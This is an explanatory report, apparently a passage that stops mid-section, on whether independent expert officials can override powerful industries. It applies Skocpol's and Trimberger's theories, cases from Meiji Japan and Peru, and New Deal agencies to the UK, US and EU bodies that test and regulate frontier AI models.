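# Insulated technical officials and industry power in AI oversight

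## The bodies that oversee AI and what it means to override industry

Several governments now employ engineers and scientists to test the most capable AI models, sometimes before companies release them. A government tester might find that a new model will help an amateur break into a power grid's control systems. The developer might see the same result, but think the danger is small and want to release the model within days. If the tester thinks the release should wait, one of them must have the final say.

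One long-standing view in the study of government is that expert officials who share a technical outlook and have few ties to an industry can push through policies that its powerful firms oppose. Historians and political scientists have debated this view using cases from Japan's modernisers after 1868 to the New Deal and the US drug regulator. AI is a new case, in which the powerful firms are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models.

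### Evaluators and regulators

The tester's options for dealing with the power-grid fault depend on the kind of body she works for. An evaluator tests models and gives advice, so its staff can describe the fault to the developer, warn ministers and perhaps publish their findings, but the developer may still release the model. A regulator can order the developer to hand over documents or change the model, and can punish a refusal. One body can do both jobs, as the EU AI Office does. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart only evaluate.

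Advice can still change a model. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, but none that the US body found. But an evaluator relies on the developer agreeing to fix a fault, while a regulator could require the fix even if the developer objected.

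### The UK, US and EU bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from 2023, according to TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony*, a Polish news report on British AI spending. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By its own account, the institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff in addition to its policy, operations and strategy teams, priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion, and access to leading models before their release. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece of September 2026, calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing cutting-edge models and traces the money to a £240 million government grant in 2025. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an additional £120 million in October 2026, which may cover several years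 and so can't simply be added to the annual £66 million. The institute has no direct regulatory power, and it sees unreleased models because developers let it.

The US body has had three names in three years. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards laboratory. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. By early November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The likely reason is a late-September executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence",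 which TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes. This report calls the body "the US centre" under all three names.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and it also assesses foreign models. Its work with American developers rests entirely on voluntary agreements and standards, and according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the frontier firms has a legal duty to listen to it. Other parts of the same department can compel companies to act. When the US government blocked two Anthropic models in 2026,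 it used export controls, and the centre was peripheral to the decision.

The centre also had no statute of its own in mid-2026. A bill to write it into law had reached a committee vote in late June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre still had no permanent director in November.

Published comparisons of the American and British budgets differ mainly because they count the American money differently. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (November 2026) gives the US centre $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. In July, Transformer had counted about $15 million and a British budget almost six times as large. AP's figure matches the yearly appropriation from Congress and is the better guide to what Congress provides each year. Transformer's is the better guide to what the centre could spend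 in 2026, because it adds half of a $10 million loan that the centre receives over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for computer systems. The two comparisons imply similar British budgets of about $80 million and a little under $90 million, both close to £66 million in dollars.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives slightly different figures again, putting the centre's existing base at $11 million and requesting another $16 million and 34 more posts, for a total of $27 million. (*NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials, Gates and Szakal (2026), puts the total at $28 million.) Congress had not settled the matter by mid-November. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the Senate had only just published its draft spending bills by then, ahead of an 11 December deadline. Even the full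 $27 million would be about a third of what the UK institute spends.

The centre's headcount is harder to establish. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the centre. NIST's budget tables list 93 posts under artificial intelligence, but these cover the laboratory's whole AI programme, of which the centre is one part.

The European Commission created the EU AI Office within its own structure by a decision of January 2024. The Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, for providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks and include those behind chatbots. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The providers' duties began in 2025, but nobody could enforce them for a year. On 2 August 2026,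 the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

The Office can begin by requesting information from a company. Under Article 91 of the Act, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. If the answers are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Office sent its first requests in late August. Fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover, and the unit that will do the evaluating has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission can also interview a company's staff and cut off its access to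 the EU market, as AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported.

Accounts of the Office's size give staff numbers but not a budget. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish article published by Dagens PS in August 2026, cites a Commission official who puts the total at about 145 staff. It also cites a researcher who estimates that about 35 of them work on the most powerful models and that this work probably needs more than 150 people. AP reported at the end of July that the Office was hiring 38 more people, but the official's total may already include some or all of them. According to Dagens PS, recruitment is slow because EU pay scales are rigid and AI companies pay far more.

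| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founded | 2023 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| Parent | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | European Commission |
| Role | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator and regulator |
| Power over developers | None | None | Can demand documents and model access, order corrections, and fine |
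| Yearly money | £66 million, before the extra £120 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | No separate figure reported |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus other teams | Less than a third of the UK institute's | About 145, some 35 of them on the most capable models |

### Autonomy, capacity, capture, insulation and override

Research on the state distinguishes state autonomy from state capacity, and both terms apply to disputes like the one over the power-grid model. State autonomy means that officials form and pursue goals that do not simply reflect the demands of social groups, classes or firms. State capacity is the staff, money, information and legal power that let officials carry out their goals against opposition.

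An agency can have autonomy or capacity without having both. In an invented country, an AI institute's forty engineers test the power-grid model and conclude, over the developer's objections, that the release should wait. The institute is autonomous, but it lacks capacity because no law obliges the developer to listen, and the developer releases the model anyway. If the country instead had an agency with four hundred staff, full access to every model and the legal power to stop a release, the result could be the same. Its director lets the developers' trade association draw up the list of faults that count as serious. Power grids are not on the list, so the agency clears the model. A month later, the agency blocks a newcomer's model within a week over a fault that is on the list. It has the capacity to stop a release, but it lacks autonomy because the industry decides which faults count.

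The model came out on Thursday in both countries, so an observer who knew only that could not tell them apart. They need different remedies, because a stronger law would have saved the forty engineers' recommendation but done nothing about the director with the borrowed list.

Capacity is the ability to act against opposition, and none of the existing bodies has all its ingredients. The UK institute has money, staff and early access to models, but no power to give orders. The EU AI Office has that power, but it has about 35 people to check the models that matter most. The US centre has little money and no authority, though Transformer reports that it has a reputation for some of the best technical talent in Washington. Early access is also less useful when it depends on the developer's goodwill, because a developer that expects a damaging finding can stop sharing. A legal right to demand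 the model does not have this weakness.

Regulatory capture means that policy serves the regulated industry at the public's expense because of the industry's influence. This definition is rightly demanding, since a decision that pleases developers is not capture if the evidence supported it. For instance, NIST says the US centre's job includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which suits American developers well. But an elected administration set that task. To call it capture, a critic would have to show that the firms' influence led the administration to set it and that the public is worse off as a result.

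A body can be insulated from industry without being insulated from politics, and vice versa. It is insulated from industry when it does not recruit its officials from the firms it oversees and those officials form no close personal or financial ties with the firms while in office. It is politically insulated when its staff, budget and findings are protected from elected politicians and their appointees. The UK institute advertises its leaders' past work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a qualification, so it is not insulated from industry in this sense, whatever those leaders now think of their old employers. The US centre is politically vulnerable because it has no statute, which makes it easy to rename or redirect. Transformer argues that writing the centre into law would help to protect it.

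Insulation from industry has to be defined separately from autonomy. Otherwise, officials with few industry ties would count as autonomous by definition, and we couldn't use cases to find out whether they form their own goals. Some officials with many ties may turn out to be more independent than others with none.

An override is an official decision that goes against the stated wishes of the main affected firms and stays in force. For example, a government overrides the developer of the power-grid model if it orders the developer to hold the model back, the developer objects, and the order stands until the fault is gone. It is not an override if the developer agrees to wait after a phone call, although the public may be just as safe, or if a court strikes the order down a week later.

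A measure that firms asked for does not override them, so the growth of a testing body is not in itself a defeat for the industry it tests. techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, had requested more money for the UK institute, and its *Budget Bytes* called the extra £120 million "a welcome win". OpenAI has urged American policymakers to give the US centre more money and support, according to AP.

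Firms also disagree with each other. Soares records that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, while X signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta did not sign. If the AI Office forced Meta to do what the signatories already do, it would override Meta, but some of Meta's competitors might welcome that. This would be weaker evidence of officials' power than a decision that all the firms had opposed.

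The definition uses industry's "stated" wishes because they are on record, where anyone can check them. They can also mislead, since a company may publicly protest a rule it can easily accept, or praise one its lobbyists are trying to block. As a result, some overrides will look bigger or smaller than they were.

An override shows that somebody in government had the will and the means to act, but not necessarily that the technical officials did. A president may block a model for his own reasons and use the testers' report as a pretext, so each case requires checking who made the decision and whether the experts' findings influenced it. The lack of an override is harder to interpret. The officials may have been too weak to act or under the industry's influence, or they may have examined the power-grid result and agreed with the developer.

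## The conditions under which officials act against dominant interests

The forty engineers who wanted to delay the power-grid model had a goal that no developer had given them. In *Bringing the State Back In* (1985), the American sociologist Theda Skocpol tried to explain when officials form such goals and act on them. She argued against most American political scientists of the 1950s and 1960s, who had treated government as an arena where interest groups compete, and against their Marxist critics, who mostly assumed that classes shape the state. Neither view easily explained officials who wanted something that no powerful group outside government had asked for.

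### Skocpol's conditions

Skocpol's central claim is that organisationally coherent groups of officials are likely to launch distinctive new policies in times of crisis, especially if they are career officials relatively insulated from the dominant economic interests. She says little about why each condition matters, but the reasons aren't hard to work out.

Coherence matters because a policy needs many people to work toward the same goal. Fifty officials who all think that landlords have too much power may never draft a law if they are scattered across ten ministries, but may draft one without being asked if they trained together and answer to one chief.

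A career official expects to spend thirty years in the service, so she has reason to care about its standing and will still be there when a slow reform takes effect. Skocpol thinks a state does best when elite graduates, many with technical training, regularly enter official careers with enough status to keep the most ambitious from leaving. She adds that a country without this pattern when it begins to industrialize will find it hard to establish later.

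An official whose family owns an estate stands to lose from land reform, so insulation from landlords removes one reason to hold back. But it doesn't give him a goal, and an official with no ties to landlords may have no interest in land reform either. Skocpol traces officials' goals to their dealings with foreign states, whose methods they may copy and whose armies they may fear, and to their need to keep order at home. Either concern can lead them to act when powerful groups are indifferent or hostile.

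A crisis gives officials an opportunity to act against dominant interests, because it makes delay more harmful and may weaken the people who would normally block a reform. Skocpol ties only new departures in policy to crisis. In calmer times, officials can develop existing policies in their own way over many years, and she finds less dramatic examples of independent officials in Britain, Sweden and the United States.

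Skocpol's claim is only about launching a policy. Whether the policy succeeds depends on state capacity, which for her starts with control of the territory, loyal and skilled staff, and plenty of money.

### Trimberger's two tests

"Relatively insulated" does not specify how few ties an official must have. The sociologist Ellen Kay Trimberger, on whose *Revolution from Above* (1978) Skocpol relies, had proposed two tests. Trimberger calls high civil or military officials relatively autonomous if they do not come from the dominant landed, commercial or industrial classes and do not form close personal and economic ties with those classes after reaching high office. A landowner's son fails the first test, while a labourer's son who becomes a general and then marries into a landowning family fails the second.

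Trimberger thus makes insulation part of what "autonomous" means, so her tests are best read as a measure of insulation alone.

Trimberger defines a revolution from above as an illegal seizure of power by high officers and officials of the old regime, with little popular participation or bloodshed. The new rulers then destroy the economic and political base of the upper class step by step. She studied Japan after 1868, Turkey under Atatürk, Egypt under Nasser and Peru after 1968.

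In Japan the officials were samurai. Their ancestors had been warriors, but most samurai had lived for generations in castle towns on stipends from their lords, and many worked as administrators. Few owned estates. In the 1850s the United States sent warships to press Japan to open its ports, and Japan lost control of its tariffs under the treaties that followed. In 1868 a group of samurai, mostly from the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū, overthrew the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that had ruled for more than 250 years. Within a decade the new rulers had abolished the lords' domains, created a conscript army and replaced the samurai's stipends with government bonds.

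The leaders of the Meiji Restoration had ended the privileges of their own class. Trimberger's tests suggest they could do this because their living came from office and they expected to hold office in the new state. Colin Barker, a Marxist writer on the Restoration, expects few people to dispute her conclusion that it produced a state able to lead Japan's industrialisation. He adds that this poses a problem for social and political theory.

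Some historians have doubted that the samurai acted alone. In 1951 the Japanese historian Tōyama Shigeki traced the Meiji state to an alliance of lower samurai, commoner landlords and merchants, which would mean that the officials failed Trimberger's second test. After heavy criticism from other historians, he removed nearly all of this argument from his 1972 edition and emphasised the foreign threat instead. This change supports Trimberger's view of the officials' ties, but it also attributes more of the outcome to the foreign threat.

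The new rulers did form ties later, when they brought back members of the old elite who had money or administrative skill. They thought these people would be the most able to lead a reaction if left outside. Whether Japan passes the second test therefore depends on the year examined.

Turkey's officials had weaker ties to commerce. Merchants from the Ottoman Empire's minorities formed its first commercial middle class early in the nineteenth century, and a Muslim one followed about fifty years later. Neither shared political power with the civil and military officials until the 1940s. After the First World War, Allied troops occupied Istanbul and a Greek army landed in the west of the country. Mustafa Kemal, an Ottoman general who later took the name Atatürk, organised an army in Anatolia, far from the capital, and won the war that followed. His government abolished the sultanate in 1922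 and the caliphate, the sultan's former religious office, in 1924.

The sultan's household and the religious establishment lost their power, but large landowners in Anatolia mostly kept their estates. Turkey therefore fits Trimberger's description of the officials better than her description of what they destroyed.

Earlier, in the nineteenth century, Ottoman officials tried to reform the bureaucracy, the provinces and the constitution while the empire was losing wars and territory. According to Weiker (1968), most of these schemes failed because the reformers were not committed to modernisation. The officials also had few business partners and faced many crises. On Weiker's reading, they lacked a shared purpose, which neither of Trimberger's tests measures. Elsewhere in her theory, however, she argues that officers become revolutionary only if they are politically united around a nationalist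 ideology.

In Egypt, army officers overthrew the king in 1952 and soon began to break up the largest estates. Officers who took power in such coups often had little administrative experience, so they had to decide which of the old elite's officials to remove as dangerous and which to keep for their skills. Insulation from dominant interests can therefore reduce a government's capacity, because the people who know how to run it may have ties to those interests.

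### Prussia, Russia and Brazil

Trimberger compares her four revolutions with reforms led by officials who kept their ties to the dominant class. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, its officials ended serfdom, but many peasants had to give up part of their land to their former lords. Russia freed its serfs in 1861, after losing the Crimean War, and made them pay for their land over decades. Many of the high officials in both countries were noble landowners, and the landowning class survived their extensive reforms.

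Trimberger's comparison of Japan with Prussia and Russia is the most useful part of her evidence because it shows that military humiliation is not enough to turn officials against the upper class. Prussia and Russia had crises too, but Prussian officials did not go as far as Japanese ones. Trimberger argues that the Prussians held back because they would have been dispossessing their own families and friends.

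The threat of peasant rebellion didn't lead Russian officials to act against dominant interests either. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, a study of the tsar's reforms, finds that peasants received less representation in elected local assemblies in districts with a history of unrest in the decade before the government set up the assemblies.

Trimberger's third contrast is Brazil, where the army took power in 1964 and kept workers and the poor out of politics. Peru's officers also took power in a coup, in 1968, but they expropriated the great landlords and mobilised peasants and workers behind the regime. The two countries are useful for comparing officers' ties with their training as explanations, because the political scientist Alfred Stepan had already explained both coups by what the officers learned at school.

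### The officers' schools in Peru and Brazil

Stepan's account, as Skocpol reports it, is about "new military professionals", career officers who had trained together at schools that taught economic planning and counterinsurgency as well as the usual military subjects. They came out believing that the state could and should direct national development and keep political order. When they later judged that order and development were in crisis, they already had a doctrine, a plan and colleagues who agreed with them.

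Skocpol's conditions of coherence and insulation explain why officials can act together against a powerful group, but not why they would all want land reform. A common training can explain that. Whether it works the same way in civilian agencies is a separate question.

*Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy* (Albertus, 2015) describes how Peru's Center for Advanced Military Studies (CAEM) and the army's intelligence school taught officers that economic and social development, including land reform, was a military responsibility. Pedro Beltrán, a prime minister who also led the landowners' National Agrarian Society, ordered CAEM to drop its non-military subjects, which angered the officers. The elite already kept a close watch on the military's budget. They also owned much of the press and dominated banking and exports, which they used to stir up opposition and restrict government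 credit when a military ruler displeased them.

The Peruvian officers also largely meet Trimberger's first test. General Juan Velasco planned the 1968 coup with a small group that included four colonels, all from the provinces, and Albertus reports that most of the key officers came from largely impoverished families. Because their training and their origins both favored acting against dominant interests, Peru alone can't show which mattered more.

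Brazil helps to separate the effect of officers' schooling from that of their ties to capitalists. Brazilian officers had a similar doctrine of planning and security, but they had learned it at the Superior War College alongside industrialists, bankers and other members of the commercial elite. Trimberger argues that Stepan could have explained the difference between the two regimes by the Brazilian officers' ties to Brazilian and multinational capitalists. On her view, both armies gained the will to govern from their schooling, but whom they governed against depended on these ties.

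A mixed classroom is a plausible explanation, but it can't be the whole one, because Peru's school also had civilians in it. *Guerra y democracia*, a Spanish-language history of the Peruvian military, lists ten army officers and one air force officer on the 1951 course. Police, civilians and officers from the other services joined in later years. The kind of civilians and the officers' family backgrounds may matter more than the number of civilians.

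It is also hard to say whether a banker at a war college belongs to the state or to society. Mitchell (1991), in *The Limits of the State*, argues that the boundary between the two is elusive and porous, and that sharper definitions won't fix this. If he is right, insulation is always a matter of degree and judgement, though researchers can still ask who paid an officer, whom he married and where he hoped to work next.

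### The choice of cases and the role of crisis

The officials in all four of Trimberger's revolutions seized the state by force. They commanded troops, so they had capacity as well as insulation, and they could ignore the courts and legislatures that might have stopped them. A civilian regulator with the same independence from the dominant class would have had to send its land reform to parliament, where opponents could weaken it. In Peru, for example, landowners' allies in Congress added so many changes to the elected government's land reform that the law passed in 1964 was nearly useless.

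Trimberger's sample also consists of successes. She defines a revolution from above partly by its result, the destruction of the upper class's base, so her cases can't include officials who tried and failed, or officials who had no ties to the upper class and left it alone. Her sample therefore shows that the officials who acted against dominant interests in four countries were insulated, but not how often insulated officials act this way. Japan and Turkey had also suggested to her that rebels need a provincial base, a condition she dropped because officers in Egypt and Peru had managed without one. That is a reasonable way to improve a theory, but because Egypt and Peru helped to shape it, they can't also serve as independent tests.

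A wider set of cases gives the argument some support. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) point out that military regimes in Egypt, Peru, Myanmar and Burkina Faso redistributed wealth while other military regimes protected the status quo, so military rule alone is not enough to bring about redistribution. Albertus's *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015) uses data from around the world since 1900 and finds that land redistribution is more common under dictatorship than under democracy. His statistical tests, as he summarises them in *Elite Splits and Redistribution under Autocracy*, link land redistribution to splits between the ruler's supporters and the landed elite, and to how far institutions constrain the ruler. The splits are close to what Trimberger's tests measure. The constraints are a separate factor, and the link to them suggests that insulated officials achieve more when nobody can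 veto them.

Crisis remains a rival explanation. All four revolutions came at moments of foreign pressure or domestic turmoil, when the upper class may have been too weak or discredited to resist anyone. Prussia and Russia are some evidence against this, but they are only two cases, and they differed from Japan in many ways besides their officials' families.

Albertus has a better test, because he compares places within one country. Between 1969 and 1980, Peru's military government expropriated about fifteen thousand properties, which made up 45% of all agricultural land. It paid the owners mostly in bonds that inflation made nearly worthless. Albertus counted the expropriations each year in 23 departments, as Peru's regions are called. Expropriations should have been concentrated where guerrillas had fought in 1965 if the officers were trying to prevent a revolution, and where the poorest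 people lived if they mainly wanted to help the poor.

Guerrilla violence was at most weakly linked to expropriation, and that link disappeared when Albertus took the other explanations into account. Poverty had no link to it. Expropriation was heaviest where large landowners held most of the land. Going from one standard deviation below average land inequality to one above it roughly doubled the number of expropriations in a department. For an average department, that meant about six hundred more properties over the whole reform.

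Part of this pattern follows from the reform law. It allowed the government to take any holding above a size limit, such as 150 hectares on the coast, so departments with more big estates were bound to lose more of them. But the officers wrote the law, and they later lowered the limits. The comparison between departments is decent evidence that they targeted the landed elite and did not pick their targets in response to local rebellion. It can't explain why they acted when they did. CAEM had been teaching since 1951, and Velasco took power only in 1968, after land invasions, a guerrilla war, a failed reform and an economic crisis.

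The most defensible reading is that a crisis makes officials act, while insulation affects whom they are willing to hurt, because officials are reluctant to harm groups they have ties to. The evidence on ties is better than a list of successful coups would suggest, but all of it concerns soldiers, and most of it concerns disputes over land.

### Officials' mistakes and self-interest

Peru's reform was an override on a very large scale, since it stayed in force despite the landowners' objections, but that doesn't mean it was wise. Skocpol warns that officials acting on their own can be "stupid or misdirected", and that several agencies can work at cross-purposes. Officials may rely on bad ideas, or their authority may cover only part of the problem. Even with skilled engineers, an agency that controls only the railways can't plan a country's transport.

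Peru's officers gave land mainly to labourers who already worked on the large estates. They left out many of the poorest rural people, including most landless workers and many indigenous communities, although no landlord had pushed them to do so. Albertus argues that this exclusion later helped Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. The movement was most active in regions such as Ayacucho and Apurímac, where the reform had been less thorough, and it drew very few members from the coastal cooperatives that had gained most from the reform.

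Skocpol also thinks that officials' actions are never really disinterested, and hypothesizes that all autonomous action by officials will in some way strengthen their own authority. Peru supports this hypothesis, since the military doubled in size under the regime and its funding more than quintupled.

Albertus goes further and treats self-interest as the main motive. A general who has just seized power needs the officers behind him to trust that he won't make a deal with the old elite. Ruining that elite can convince them, because he can't then turn to it for support. It also removes a rival that could fund the next coup. In his earlier thesis, *Political regimes and redistribution* (2011), Albertus reports that dictators who expropriated tended to stay in office longer than those who did not.

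Officials with no obligations to an industry may still be loyal to their colleagues. A testing body with no ties to developers could exaggerate a danger to win a larger budget, and its independence from industry would be no reason to believe it. This possibility weakens the case that insulation leads to good policy, but not the claim that it makes officials independent of industry.

### Governments' dependence on private investment

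Some theorists think officials' backgrounds hardly matter. The Marxist theorist Nicos Poulantzas held that every capitalist state is relatively autonomous and always works to keep capitalism stable, whatever ties its officials have to dominant interests. Skocpol finds this frustrating because Poulantzas simply assumes it. If the theory fits officials both with and without such ties, no comparison between Prussia and Japan could count against it.

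The American sociologist Fred Block gave a more testable argument in *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977). Officials need tax revenue and public support, and both depend on a healthy economy, which in turn depends on how much private owners invest. If a government frightens owners, they invest less, jobs and revenue fall, and voters blame the people in charge. Officials who foresee this avoid frightening investors. Owners don't have to bribe anyone or even want to influence policy, since each is only looking after their own money.

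Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, reached a similar conclusion in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He argued that a government can forbid a firm to do something, but in a market economy it can't order the firm to build a factory. It has to offer inducements, so officials listen to business more closely than to other groups.

If Block and Lindblom are right, passing Trimberger's tests gives an official little freedom, because officials fear a collapse in investment whatever their social background. Block makes an exception for wars and deep depressions. Investors' confidence counts for less when the government is directing much of the economy or investment has already collapsed, so officials can push through reforms that business dislikes. Skocpol also expects new policies in a crisis, but in Block's account officials gain this freedom because investors temporarily lose their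 power to block reforms, and whether the officials are insulated matters much less.

The record of Peru's second military ruler, General Francisco Morales Bermúdez, offers evidence for both sides. He replaced Velasco in 1975, during mounting economic trouble, and at first kept up the pace of expropriations, which peaked in 1976. Then he changed the law that gave workers a share in running industrial firms, devalued the currency and opened talks with the International Monetary Fund. He slowed the land reform but never reversed it. This is roughly what Block would predict, since the government needed investment and foreign loans, and it retreated most sharply where investors' confidence mattered most.

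But ties had also changed. Albertus notes that urban business elites had formed tacit alliances with newly powerful cabinet members, so the retreat could also support Trimberger's second test. The two explanations may be connected, if a government that needs investors starts appointing people investors trust.

The kind of property also matters, and it makes the investment objection stronger for AI than it was for Peruvian land. Landlords couldn't move their estates abroad, and the land could still grow sugar under new owners. An AI developer can keep a model out of a country or build its next data centre elsewhere, and a government that seized its offices would not get its future models. The objection applies most to a regulator like the EU AI Office, and much less to an evaluator.

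## Expert officials in democracies and the New Deal farm programme

Velasco's officers closed Peru's Congress before they broke up the country's estates. Officials in a democracy can't close the legislature, but Skocpol thought they could still pursue their own goals in some policy areas and at certain times. She relied on two books by other political scientists and on her own research into the New Deal, the programmes that President Franklin Roosevelt launched from 1933 in response to the Great Depression.

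### Pensions in Britain and Sweden

Hugh Heclo's *Modern Social Politics in Britain and Sweden* (1974) follows the two countries' policies on unemployment insurance and old-age pensions over several decades. Heclo concluded that civil servants had contributed more consistently to these policies than parties or interest groups. A slump or an election could convince people that the government had to act, but it rarely settled what the government should do. Civil servants often had an answer, because they had run the last scheme and knew where it had failed.

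A pension scheme might reject applicants whose savings are too high. A party may promise to treat old people more generously, but the official who has handled ten thousand refusals knows which savings limit excludes the most people and how much raising it would cost. When the minister asks for a bill, her draft may be the only workable one.

Swedish civil servants shaped policy more than British ones did. Sweden had a centralised bureaucracy before it industrialised or became a full democracy, so its officials could take the lead in proposing schemes for the whole population.

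Heclo's evidence shows that officials can write policy under elected governments. It is weaker evidence that they can defeat a powerful industry, since a government can easily adopt a civil servant's pension design if employers don't much mind it. Skocpol also points out that Heclo could have said more about why officials acted when they did. His evidence does include their worries about disorder among the unemployed and their close attention to what other countries had tried.

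### American companies' raw materials abroad

Stephen Krasner's *Defending the National Interest* (1978) comes closer to the question of overrides because it covers a subject on which business and government could easily want different things. American companies produced raw materials in foreign countries where the US government had its own diplomatic and military aims. Krasner examined twentieth-century disputes to see whether the companies' short-term wishes had defined the national interest. He found that policy was most likely to depart from those wishes when military intervention or broad beliefs about America's role in the world were at stake.

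Krasner credits the White House and the State Department, which he describes as highly insulated from particular pressures. Skocpol complains that he never says what makes an agency insulated. The source could be how the department recruits, how long its staff stay or who controls its budget, but Krasner mostly looks at how much influence Congress has over each part of the executive. This is a serious gap because, without a separate measure of insulation, he can't use his cases to show that it made the difference.

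Skocpol also suspects that the president and his diplomats may have disappointed particular companies while serving business as a whole. Krasner's central figures are an elected president and the secretary of state he appoints. His book is decent evidence that the US government can act against large firms, but it offers little evidence on whether technical officials can.

### Business writes the industrial codes

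The United States was an unlikely place to find powerful officials. It had no prestigious career civil service like Sweden's, and it divided authority among the states, Congress, the courts and the president. *State Capacity and Economic Intervention in the Early New Deal* (Skocpol and Finegold, 1982) compares two agencies that the federal government created within weeks of each other, one for industry and one for farming. Both had sweeping powers over prices and production.

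By 1932 industrialists had large firms and effective trade associations, and they agreed on one demand, that the government should relax the antitrust laws and let each industry coordinate its own prices and output. Farmers were split among rival national associations with different plans. Anyone who thought that the best-organised group wins would therefore have expected industry to win.

Roosevelt signed the National Industrial Recovery Act on 16 June 1933, giving industrialists most of what they had asked for. The new National Recovery Administration (NRA) would approve a legally binding "code of fair competition" for each industry. In return, every code had to include minimum wages, maximum hours and the workers' right to organise.

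Roosevelt made the NRA an independent agency under General Hugh Johnson, a veteran of the board that had mobilised American industry in the First World War. He could have put it in the Department of Commerce, but Skocpol and Finegold doubt that this would have helped. As secretary of commerce in the 1920s, Herbert Hoover had used his officials mainly to help trade associations cooperate, so the department had little experience of regulating anyone. Johnson had to build a staff from nothing, and it eventually grew to more than 3,000 people. His deputies came almost entirely from business, and some of them negotiated codes with the industries they had come from.

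The government also knew little about how industries worked. Suppose a mill owner told one of Johnson's deputies that a shorter working week would bankrupt half the mills in Georgia. The deputy could ask for the figures, but the mills and their trade association held most of them. Even an official with no sympathy for the owners would have found it hard to disprove the claim.

Johnson got codes for the major industries by October 1933, and the NRA eventually approved more than 500, which covered about 96% of American industry. Business leaders filled the codes with loopholes in the labour rules and provisions that cut production and raised prices. Trade associations and executives then chose and staffed most of the authorities that ran the codes. Workers had representatives on fewer than 10% of these authorities at first, and consumers on 2%.

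This arrangement soon went wrong, although it looks like a complete victory for industry. Almost any group of businessmen could call itself an industry, so a single firm might come under several codes and receive contradictory orders. Large firms also fought small ones, and chain stores fought independent shops. The NRA couldn't settle these disputes with any authority because the businesses involved ran it.

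Even the best-run code had trouble. The Cotton Textile Institute, a trade association, wrote the first code that the NRA approved and kept officials out of its affairs. But its mills agreed to cut output only after unsold cloth had hurt most of them. By the summer of 1934 the institute's leaders could see that someone should watch the statistics and order cuts sooner, but that person might be a government expert, which the mill owners were determined to avoid.

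Experts with their own ideas later appeared inside the NRA. They spoke up for workers and consumers. Business leaders had never dealt with such officials before and saw them as a threat. The Supreme Court struck down the industrial codes in May 1935, and Congress did not replace them. That summer Congress passed the Wagner Act, which protected independent labour unions, an outcome industrialists had badly wanted to avoid.

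### Economists run the farm programme

Farmers in 1933 were producing more than they could sell at a tolerable price. The Agricultural Adjustment Act, which Roosevelt signed on 12 May, aimed to restore "parity", the ratio between farm prices and industrial prices before the First World War. The new Agricultural Adjustment Administration (AAA) could pay farmers to grow less, using money from a tax on the companies that milled, packed or otherwise processed the crops.

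A government that pays farmers to grow less needs good records of what they usually plant. Suppose a wheat farmer usually plants 100 acres. If he alone cuts to 85, the price of wheat doesn't change and he loses money. If every farmer cuts by the same share, the price rises, and the government's payment gives each of them a reason to join in. But the payment also gives him a reason to plant 110 acres and claim that he usually plants 130, and an agency that can't check this claim would pay him for planting 10 acres more than usual.

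The AAA could check such claims because it was part of the Department of Agriculture. The department's Bureau of Agricultural Economics had compiled crop statistics for years, and the AAA used them to work out each farmer's base production and payment. The department also supervised the Extension Service, whose agents already worked with farmers and could organise local committees to run the programme. Johnson had no comparable statistical bureau or field service.

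Its staff also had much in common. Many had studied at the land-grant colleges, which the federal government had supported since the Civil War, and had then moved between the colleges, the experiment stations and the department. Skocpol and Finegold compare them with the officers in Alfred Stepan's account of Peru because the staff had learned together to see farming as part of a national economy that the government could manage. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has shown that the department's reputation was older still.

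*Recovering the Agricultural New Deal* describes one of these economists, M. L. Wilson, who had been a tenant farmer and a county extension agent in Montana. Before 1933, Wilson had argued for government production controls but had not persuaded the farm organisations or Congress. When the AAA opened, he gave up the chance to become assistant secretary of agriculture and instead ran the AAA's wheat section, where he could put the idea into practice.

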